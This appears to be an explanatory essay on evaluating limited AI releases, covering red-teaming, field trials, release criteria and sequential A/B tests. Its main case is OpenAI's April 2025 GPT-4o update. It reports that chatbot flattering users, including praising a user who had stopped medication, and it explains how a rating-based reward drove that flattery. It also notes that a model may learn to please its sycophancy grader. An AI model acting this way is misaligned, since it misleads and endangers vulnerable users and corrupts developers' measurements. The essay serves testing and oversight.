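*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could enrol as a red-teamer, and 457 people did. In September and October 2024, they competed to make the applications break their rules as often as possible. Afterwards they stated how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked and whether they had caused any harm outside the assigned scenario. The last question is an easy way to find problems that a structured test wasn't designed to look for.

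Field testers began with a free session on any topic. They then used each application for its assigned purpose, in their own words and for as long as they wanted. They filled in a questionnaire about whether the answers were helpful and accurate, and how likely they were to watch the series, cook the meal or take the trip. Another advantage of this method, according to Schwartz and colleagues, is that a developer can hardly train a model on the test in advance when thousands of people will write their own prompts.

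NIST's annotators gave these scores for broken rules, such as revealing a spoiler or ignoring an allergy, where 10 is worst.

| | Trip planner | TV spoilers | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Red-teaming | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Field testing | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

Red-teaming scored higher than field testing for every application, but ordinary requests also broke some of the rules. In their uncalibrated answers to this question, the annotators could not decide in 111 of 741 cases (15%).

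Field testing scored worst for superfluous information, at 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 for the three applications. Red teams tend to ignore faults like wordy answers. The scores are oddly close for three different applications. NIST collected only 65 annotations, from two annotators, in the category that includes this question, so the scores may reflect the annotators or the scale more than the applications.

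The meal planner did much worse on fixed prompts than with people. In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) offer three possible explanations: users may have missed faults that the annotators spotted, the model may struggle with single scripted prompts, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. They also note that the high risk scores came from small samples. NIST takes the worst score from the three methods as an application's overall score, so eight prompts about a barbecue were enough to give the meal planner the highest overall risk score.

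Small samples are a problem for the field tests too. Greenberg and colleagues had questionnaires from 51 red-teamers and only 19 field testers for the three applications. A developer who copies the pilot's design should recruit more participants. In September 2026, NIST published a manual for planning evaluations of this kind.

### Why real users are hard to replace

Bean and colleagues ran a much larger study, recruiting 1,298 people to use chatbots to help them make medical decisions. The models scored well on their own, but the people using them did not. Simulated patients, played by a language model, also poorly predicted how real participants would do.

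Even with a capable model, people may leave out a symptom because they don't know that it matters, or pick the wrong illness from the model's list of possibilities. A simulated patient is likely to describe its symptoms clearly and read the whole reply. Simulated users still help developers find crashes and obvious errors before a trial, but they are a bad substitute for the trial itself when the outcome depends on what people understand.

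An ordinary beta would also have missed this result. Testers rarely know the right diagnosis, so they can't report that they reached the wrong one, and their logs don't show what they decided after closing the chat. The researchers could measure the gap because they set the cases and could check each decision.

### A two-week plan

The 1,000-person trial is long enough for staff to use open methods first and structured ones second. In the first week, testers get a free-text form where they can describe what they expected, what happened and how serious it was, and attach the conversation. Staff interview 20 testers chosen at random, because the most talkative ones will come forward anyway. A tool like Clio groups the week's 70,000 conversations for about $34. Staff also read every report that testers rated as serious and 200 random conversations from testers who have agreed to this.

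Suppose open feedback produces 300 complaints, mostly about slow or wordy replies. Six are about wrong dates in document summaries, and one of the testers who reported this nearly missed the deadline for an appeal. Even with so few complaints, that near miss is a good reason to measure how often summaries contain wrong dates.

The staff then need a definition. They might decide that a summary fails if it gives a date that differs from the one in the document, but not if it leaves a date out. To test the definition, two people label the same summaries separately. Simple agreement is misleading for rare faults. If each person flags 2% of the summaries at random, they will agree about 96% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

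$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two reviewers agree on 98% of summaries and would agree on 96% by chance, kappa is $(0.98 - 0.96)/(1 - 0.96) = 0.5$, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. They should discuss the summaries they disagree on, rewrite the definition and try again.

In the second week, the developer measures the fault in new conversations. The first week's conversations could overstate how common the fault is, since it may have been noticed because it happened to be unusually frequent that week. If 5% of the 70,000 new conversations are requests for summaries, there are 3,500 to check. A grader model flags 90 of them, and staff confirm that 56 contain a wrong date.

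The grader will also have missed some. To estimate how many, staff put wrong dates into 100 correct summaries and find that it catches 80. The estimated error rate is therefore

$$\frac{56}{0.8 \times 3{,}500} = 2\%$$

or about 70 wrong dates in the week. If the first week was similar, the six complaints represented fewer than one in ten of the errors. The true rate could be higher than 2%, since the errors that staff invent may be easier to catch than the ones the model makes. The developer can use the same definition and grader on the next version. If the fix halves the error rate, the number of confirmed errors should fall from 56 to about 28, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

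This still doesn't show how often a wrong date misleads anyone. To find out, the developer can recruit 200 people who were not in the beta, give each of them an invented letter and a summary, and ask when they would have to reply. Half of the summaries contain a wrong date. The fault is much more serious if most people trust the summary than if most check the letter. Red-teamers can also put together a set of awkward documents, such as scanned letters or letters with dates like 3/4/2026, which means 4 March in the United States and 3 April in Britain. The developer can then test every new version on this set.

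The free-text form should stay open during the second week. If testers keep sending serious complaints that fit none of the categories, the list is incomplete, and the developer should return to the open methods before relying on the measured rates.

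## Deciding whether to widen, pause or withdraw access

It is safer for a developer to decide before a trial begins which results would lead it to widen, pause or withdraw access. By the end of the trial, the developer has measured failure rates and received complaints, but may well have promised customers a launch date too, and it is tempting to explain away a bad result.

### A decision procedure

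1. Before the trial, the developer writes down its criteria for widening, pausing and withdrawing access, and how staff will measure each one.
2. It names someone who can pause the release at once without asking permission, and someone else who must agree before it resumes. Neither should have a bonus that depends on the product's growth.
3. It widens access in steps, with a decision between them.
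4. It keeps the previous version ready to run and practises switching back.
5. It repeats the same measurements at every step, because later users may behave differently from earlier ones.

For the 1,000-person chatbot trial described earlier, the criteria might look like this.

| Signal | Threshold | Immediate action | Before access widens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe incident | One confirmed case, such as encouragement of self-harm | Withdraw the version the same day | Staff find the cause, the fix passes a new test, and the stage starts again |
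| Rising failure rate | Strong evidence that 4% of summaries contain a wrong date, instead of the accepted 2% | Admit nobody new | The rate returns to 2% in new conversations |
| Unexplained qualitative warning | Two experienced testers independently describe the same odd behaviour, and no existing test measures it | Hold the release at its present size for up to five working days | Staff test for the behaviour, or explain in writing why it is harmless |

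One severe case is enough to withdraw access because a trial is so small compared with a full release. The developer learns almost nothing from one wrong date, so that row requires statistical evidence. The qualitative warning has no numerical threshold, so the rule instead limits how long it can delay the release. Without that limit, vague feelings could block a launch forever or, more probably, managers would learn to ignore them.

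The size of the steps matters too. If a stage of $n$ conversations produces no severe incident, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about $3/n$, by the rule of three. At that rate, a next stage $m$ times as large would produce

$$mn \times \frac{3}{n} = 3m$$

incidents on average. Growing tenfold therefore risks up to about 30 incidents and growing threefold about nine, whatever the size of the first stage. Caution takes time, though. Going from 1,000 users to a million takes three tenfold steps or seven threefold ones.

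Companies differ in who can stop a release, and few outsiders can check how the rules work in practice. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers the most dangerous capabilities, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards but has no veto. The company's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI's arrangement for internal use of its Astra models is closer to the procedure above. Its monitoring system alerts staff who can stop a task, and the models go through a period of restricted use before more employees get them as coding agents.

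### Why repeated looks at an A/B test mislead

Staff who run an A/B test usually check a dashboard every morning. Suppose the new version is no different from the old one, and staff will declare a difference as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05. Looking once, at the end, gives them a 5% chance of wrongly declaring one, but looking every day for 14 days raises that chance to about 22%. It would be 51% with 14 separate experiments, but it is lower here because each day's total includes the data from the days before.

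The problem gets worse the more often the results are checked. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) notes that the chance of a false positive approaches 100% if the test runs forever. For *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), researchers simulated a survey experiment with no real effect and analysed the results after every ten respondents, from 100 up to 2,500. Ordinary p-values produced far too many false positives, while p-values designed for continuous monitoring kept the rate below 5%.

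Sequential tests allow early looks but require stronger evidence at each one. *Some Statistical and Data Challenges When Building Early-Stage Digital Experimentation* (2024) describes two families of these tests, including group sequential tests, in which staff plan the number of looks in advance. With five looks, one common rule is to declare a difference only if the p-value is below about 0.016, which keeps the overall chance of declaring a difference that doesn't exist at 5%.

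The other family, sequential probability ratio tests, allows a look after every observation. Take the wrong dates in the table. If staff have checked $n$ summaries and found $x$ with a wrong date, they calculate

$$L = \left(\frac{0.04}{0.02}\right)^{x} \left(\frac{0.96}{0.98}\right)^{n-x}$$

The likelihood ratio $L$ is how many times more probable the results are if the true rate of summaries with a wrong date is 4% than if it is 2%. The developer pauses if $L$ reaches 20 and accepts the 2% rate if $L$ falls to 1/20. The trial produces about 500 summaries a day. If 19 of the first 500 contain a wrong date, $L$ is about 26 and the developer pauses. If only 10 do, $L$ is about 0.04 and this criterion no longer prevents the developer from widening access.

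Checking $L$ often does not invalidate the test. If the true rate is 2%, each new summary multiplies $L$ by 2 with probability 0.02 and by 0.96/0.98 with probability 0.98. The average of these multipliers is exactly 1, so $L$ stays at its starting value of 1 on average. At most one trial in 20 can ever reach 20, because otherwise those trials alone would pull the average above 1. If the true rate is 4%, the test needs roughly 400 summaries on average, while a test of fixed size with the same error rates needs about 760.

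*Always Valid Inference* (2015) applies the same idea to ordinary dashboards, using p-values that remain valid whenever staff check them. The arithmetic above assumes that the summaries are independent, so if several come from the same person, they need the design-effect correction described earlier.

Sequential tests guard against mistaking a chance difference for a real one. They would not have helped OpenAI in April 2025, when users probably did prefer the new version.

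### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The fullest outside account comes from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI's engineers had made many candidate versions of the GPT-4o update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety evaluations. In the A/B tests, users preferred the replies of one candidate, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

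According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users, and set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. In both accounts, staff raised a concern and OpenAI launched anyway because the user data looked good.

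OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Users complained at once. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more disturbing reports. In one, a user mentioned stopping their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

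By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation, and this quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. That is fast for a product with 500 million weekly users, but by then a very large number of people had used the faulty version for several days.

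#### The part played by ratings

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

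An invented example shows how this can happen. A user presents a weak business plan. The main signal scores honest criticism at 0.8 and flattery at 0.6, while user ratings score criticism at 0.5 and flattery at 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, flattery gets the higher total when

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w$$

which simplifies to $w > 1/3$. At a weight of 30%, training still favours criticism. At 40%, it favours flattery. OpenAI has not published its real weights, but a tipping point of this kind would explain why changes that had each looked beneficial did harm in combination.

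OpenAI had trained the model to produce replies that people rate highly, and its A/B test then mostly checked whether people rated the replies highly. Such a test can show that the training worked, but not whether highly rated replies help people. Developers can therefore approve a harmful change if their trial with real users measures only what those users like at the time.

The public complaints are consistent with the A/B result. If most users mildly enjoy flattery and a minority can't stand it, the average rating still goes up. Before the launch, that minority also didn't have thousands of other people to compare experiences with.

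Under the third rule in the table, the tone team's objection would have held the update for up to five working days. That was enough time to run a rough test, since Anthropic had already developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022. Expert testers dislike something about almost every new version, and a company that stopped for each complaint would rarely release anything. But a week's delay would have done OpenAI very little harm, and the concern came from the people it employed to judge exactly this.

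#### Rolling back to what?

OpenAI described the version it restored as more balanced. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, this version, called GG and released in late March, was one of the updates Altman had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI did not want to restore an earlier version because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

If a severe incident occurs during a trial, staff should test the previous version with the same prompts before rolling back to it. Otherwise they may return everyone to a version with the same fault and stop looking for it.

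### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

OpenAI published a list of changes within days. The public evidence on them is uneven.

| Promise | Carried out? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before a launch | Yes | Published scores for GPT-5 |
| Improve A/B tests | Yes, at least once | A direct measure of sycophancy in GPT-5's early A/B tests |
| Block launches over behaviour, even on qualitative signals alone | Partly | New standard tests, but no clear case of a block on qualitative grounds |
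| Add an opt-in alpha phase in some cases | Unclear | Early access for selected partners, which is a different thing |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Unclear | Hard to see from outside |
| Announce even subtle changes | Yes, at least once | A notice about a "warmer" GPT-5 |

The promise to test for sycophancy has the best evidence of being kept. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that on a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, OpenAI also found 69% less sycophancy in a random sample of replies to free users and 75% less in replies to paying users. Unlike the April test, which measured how users reacted, these tests measured the model's behaviour.

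OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in GPT-5's training. If the evaluation used a similar grader, some of the improvement could come from the model learning to score well with that grader, much as GPT-4o had learned to please users. An outside check is more convincing. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested both models in ChatGPT's own interface and found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic and pushed back more, but still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn.

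The alpha phase is the OpenAI promise most relevant to limited releases, but it is unclear whether the company ever ran one. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback on GPT-5.5, but they were not ordinary users who had opted in. An alpha would also have needed better questions than the A/B test, because volunteers who only press thumbs-up would have approved HH too.

### Harms that take months to appear

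Some harms develop too slowly for a short trial to detect. One example is what OpenAI calls emotional reliance, which includes an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. Someone in the early stages of such an attachment would probably rate the chatbot highly.

They would also come back every day, which makes the return rate hard to interpret. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the company watches whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is often true, but dependence also raises the return rate. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues that companies probably optimise for retention anyway, because helpfulness is harder to measure. This is a guess about companies' private dashboards, though the Times's account of HH is consistent with it.

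OpenAI began studying the question before the April update. It worked with researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to analyse survey answers from more than 4,000 users and recruit 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the outcomes, since lonely people may talk to a chatbot more.

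Warnings from users were less clear. In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other leaders received a stream of odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations, and did not yet search conversations for signs of distress. The Times later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases can't establish how often ChatGPT caused a crisis. HH was public for only a few days, so most of the concern must be about other versions.

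OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. In a cohort of 1,000, that is one or two people. A developer would need about 16,000 users on each version to have an 80% chance of noticing that a new version doubles the rate.

It would also need to follow them for longer, and differently:

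- Staff ask about loneliness, sleep and time spent with other people before the trial starts, and again every month. The chat logs can't show whether someone has stopped seeing friends.
- They assign users to versions at random and keep the groups separate for the whole period. Otherwise they can't tell whether the chatbot makes people lonely or lonely people use the chatbot.
- They contact people who stop using the product, who may have left because it was bad for them.
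- They decide in advance when to step in. Nobody should watch a tester get steadily worse for the sake of a complete data set.

Slow harms are hard to study because models change faster than people do. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, so a six-month study would have outlasted most of the versions it covered. One solution is to keep a small random group on an old version through several updates and compare it with everyone else. This measures the combined effect of the updates, which is what matters for a slow harm, but it can't show which update caused the harm. The group would also have to get urgent safety fixes, which would make the comparison less clean.

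### Turning a finding into a test and a fix

A finding is of little use unless the developer acts on it. One example is the conversation with the user who had stopped their medication and heard signals through the walls. The developer can use it in four ways.

To build the evaluation, staff write a few hundred variations in which people announce risky decisions, then score the model's replies. They should include some good decisions, such as stopping a drug on a doctor's advice, or the model may pass by criticising every decision. In the red-team scenario, testers play the same person over 50 messages and try to win the model's approval gradually. The safeguard could be new training or a classifier that sends such conversations to a more careful model. The product rule might block the launch of any version that does worse on the evaluation than the one it replaces.

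OpenAI took a similar approach to emotional reliance. It defined the problem, measured it, had outside clinicians review the definitions, retrained the model and measured again. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

Developers usually test a fix on conversations that went wrong, which can make the fix look more effective than it is. Suppose a model fails at random on 10% of 1,000 prompts. If staff collect the 100 failures and rerun the same model on those prompts without changing anything, it will fail about 10 times, an apparent 90% drop in failures. Developers therefore have to rerun the old version on the same prompts and compare the new version with that result.

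OpenAI ran its new test on both the old and new versions of GPT-5. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the August version gave acceptable replies in 50.7% of difficult conversations about emotional reliance, and the October version in 97.6%, so unacceptable replies fell by about 95%. In production traffic, OpenAI estimated a fall of about 80%. Clinicians who compared the October version with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesirable answers. These figures needn't match because their baselines differ, but the largest improvement came from the company's own automated test. The clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, which is another reason to be cautious about the 97.6% score.

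A fix can make the model worse in other ways, so staff should rerun the other tests too. The October version did better in nearly every safety category, but its rate of made-up answers on a set of factual questions rose from 49% to 52%.

Developers also need fresh test cases, since a model can learn the old ones. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran attacks that had beaten earlier models. Half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an automated attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. A model that resists only the attacks it trained on will do worse on those prompts.

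Finally, fixes and faults may both be temporary. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, the August snapshot of GPT-5 that developers use through the API showed about ten times as many negative behaviours as positive ones. In October, positive behaviours outnumbered negative ones by a similar margin. A developer who had measured only once would have missed this improvement, or a decline had there been one.

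### Pressure to widen early

There is good evidence that commercial goals affected these decisions at OpenAI. By April 2025, the share of people who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team, and the GPT-4o update known internally as HH did well on it. In the same month, according to Georgetown Law, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had substantially cut the time and resources for safety testing. More time might not have exposed the update's sycophancy, because nobody had planned to test for it, but it would have given people with doubts about the update longer to make their case.

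OpenAI faced the same pressure again after the fix. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and within weeks OpenAI made it friendlier. In a notice quoted by a user in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, OpenAI said that internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", but gave no figures. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. A linked memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. That month, OpenAI also published its progress in reducing emotional reliance.

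Competition can also influence the criteria. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since holding back achieves less once a rival has released a system with the same risks, but it gives every company a reason to watch what the least careful developer does.

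Commercial pressure doesn't always favour launching. OpenAI withdrew HH within days partly because its users were furious, and it shipped GPT-5 although a less flattering chatbot might lose some of them. Legal risk is growing too. *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 for records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention. The subpoena proves nothing about the company's conduct, but a product manager who overrules a warning now has to consider that a prosecutor may read the messages about it.

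However, complaints and lawsuits come after the harm, and they work best for faults that people can see. For faults that are slower to appear or harder to see, a developer could publish its release criteria before the trial and the results afterwards, as OpenAI did with its forecasts for GPT-5.4. The developer could still launch a model that had missed a threshold, but it would have to disclose the miss.
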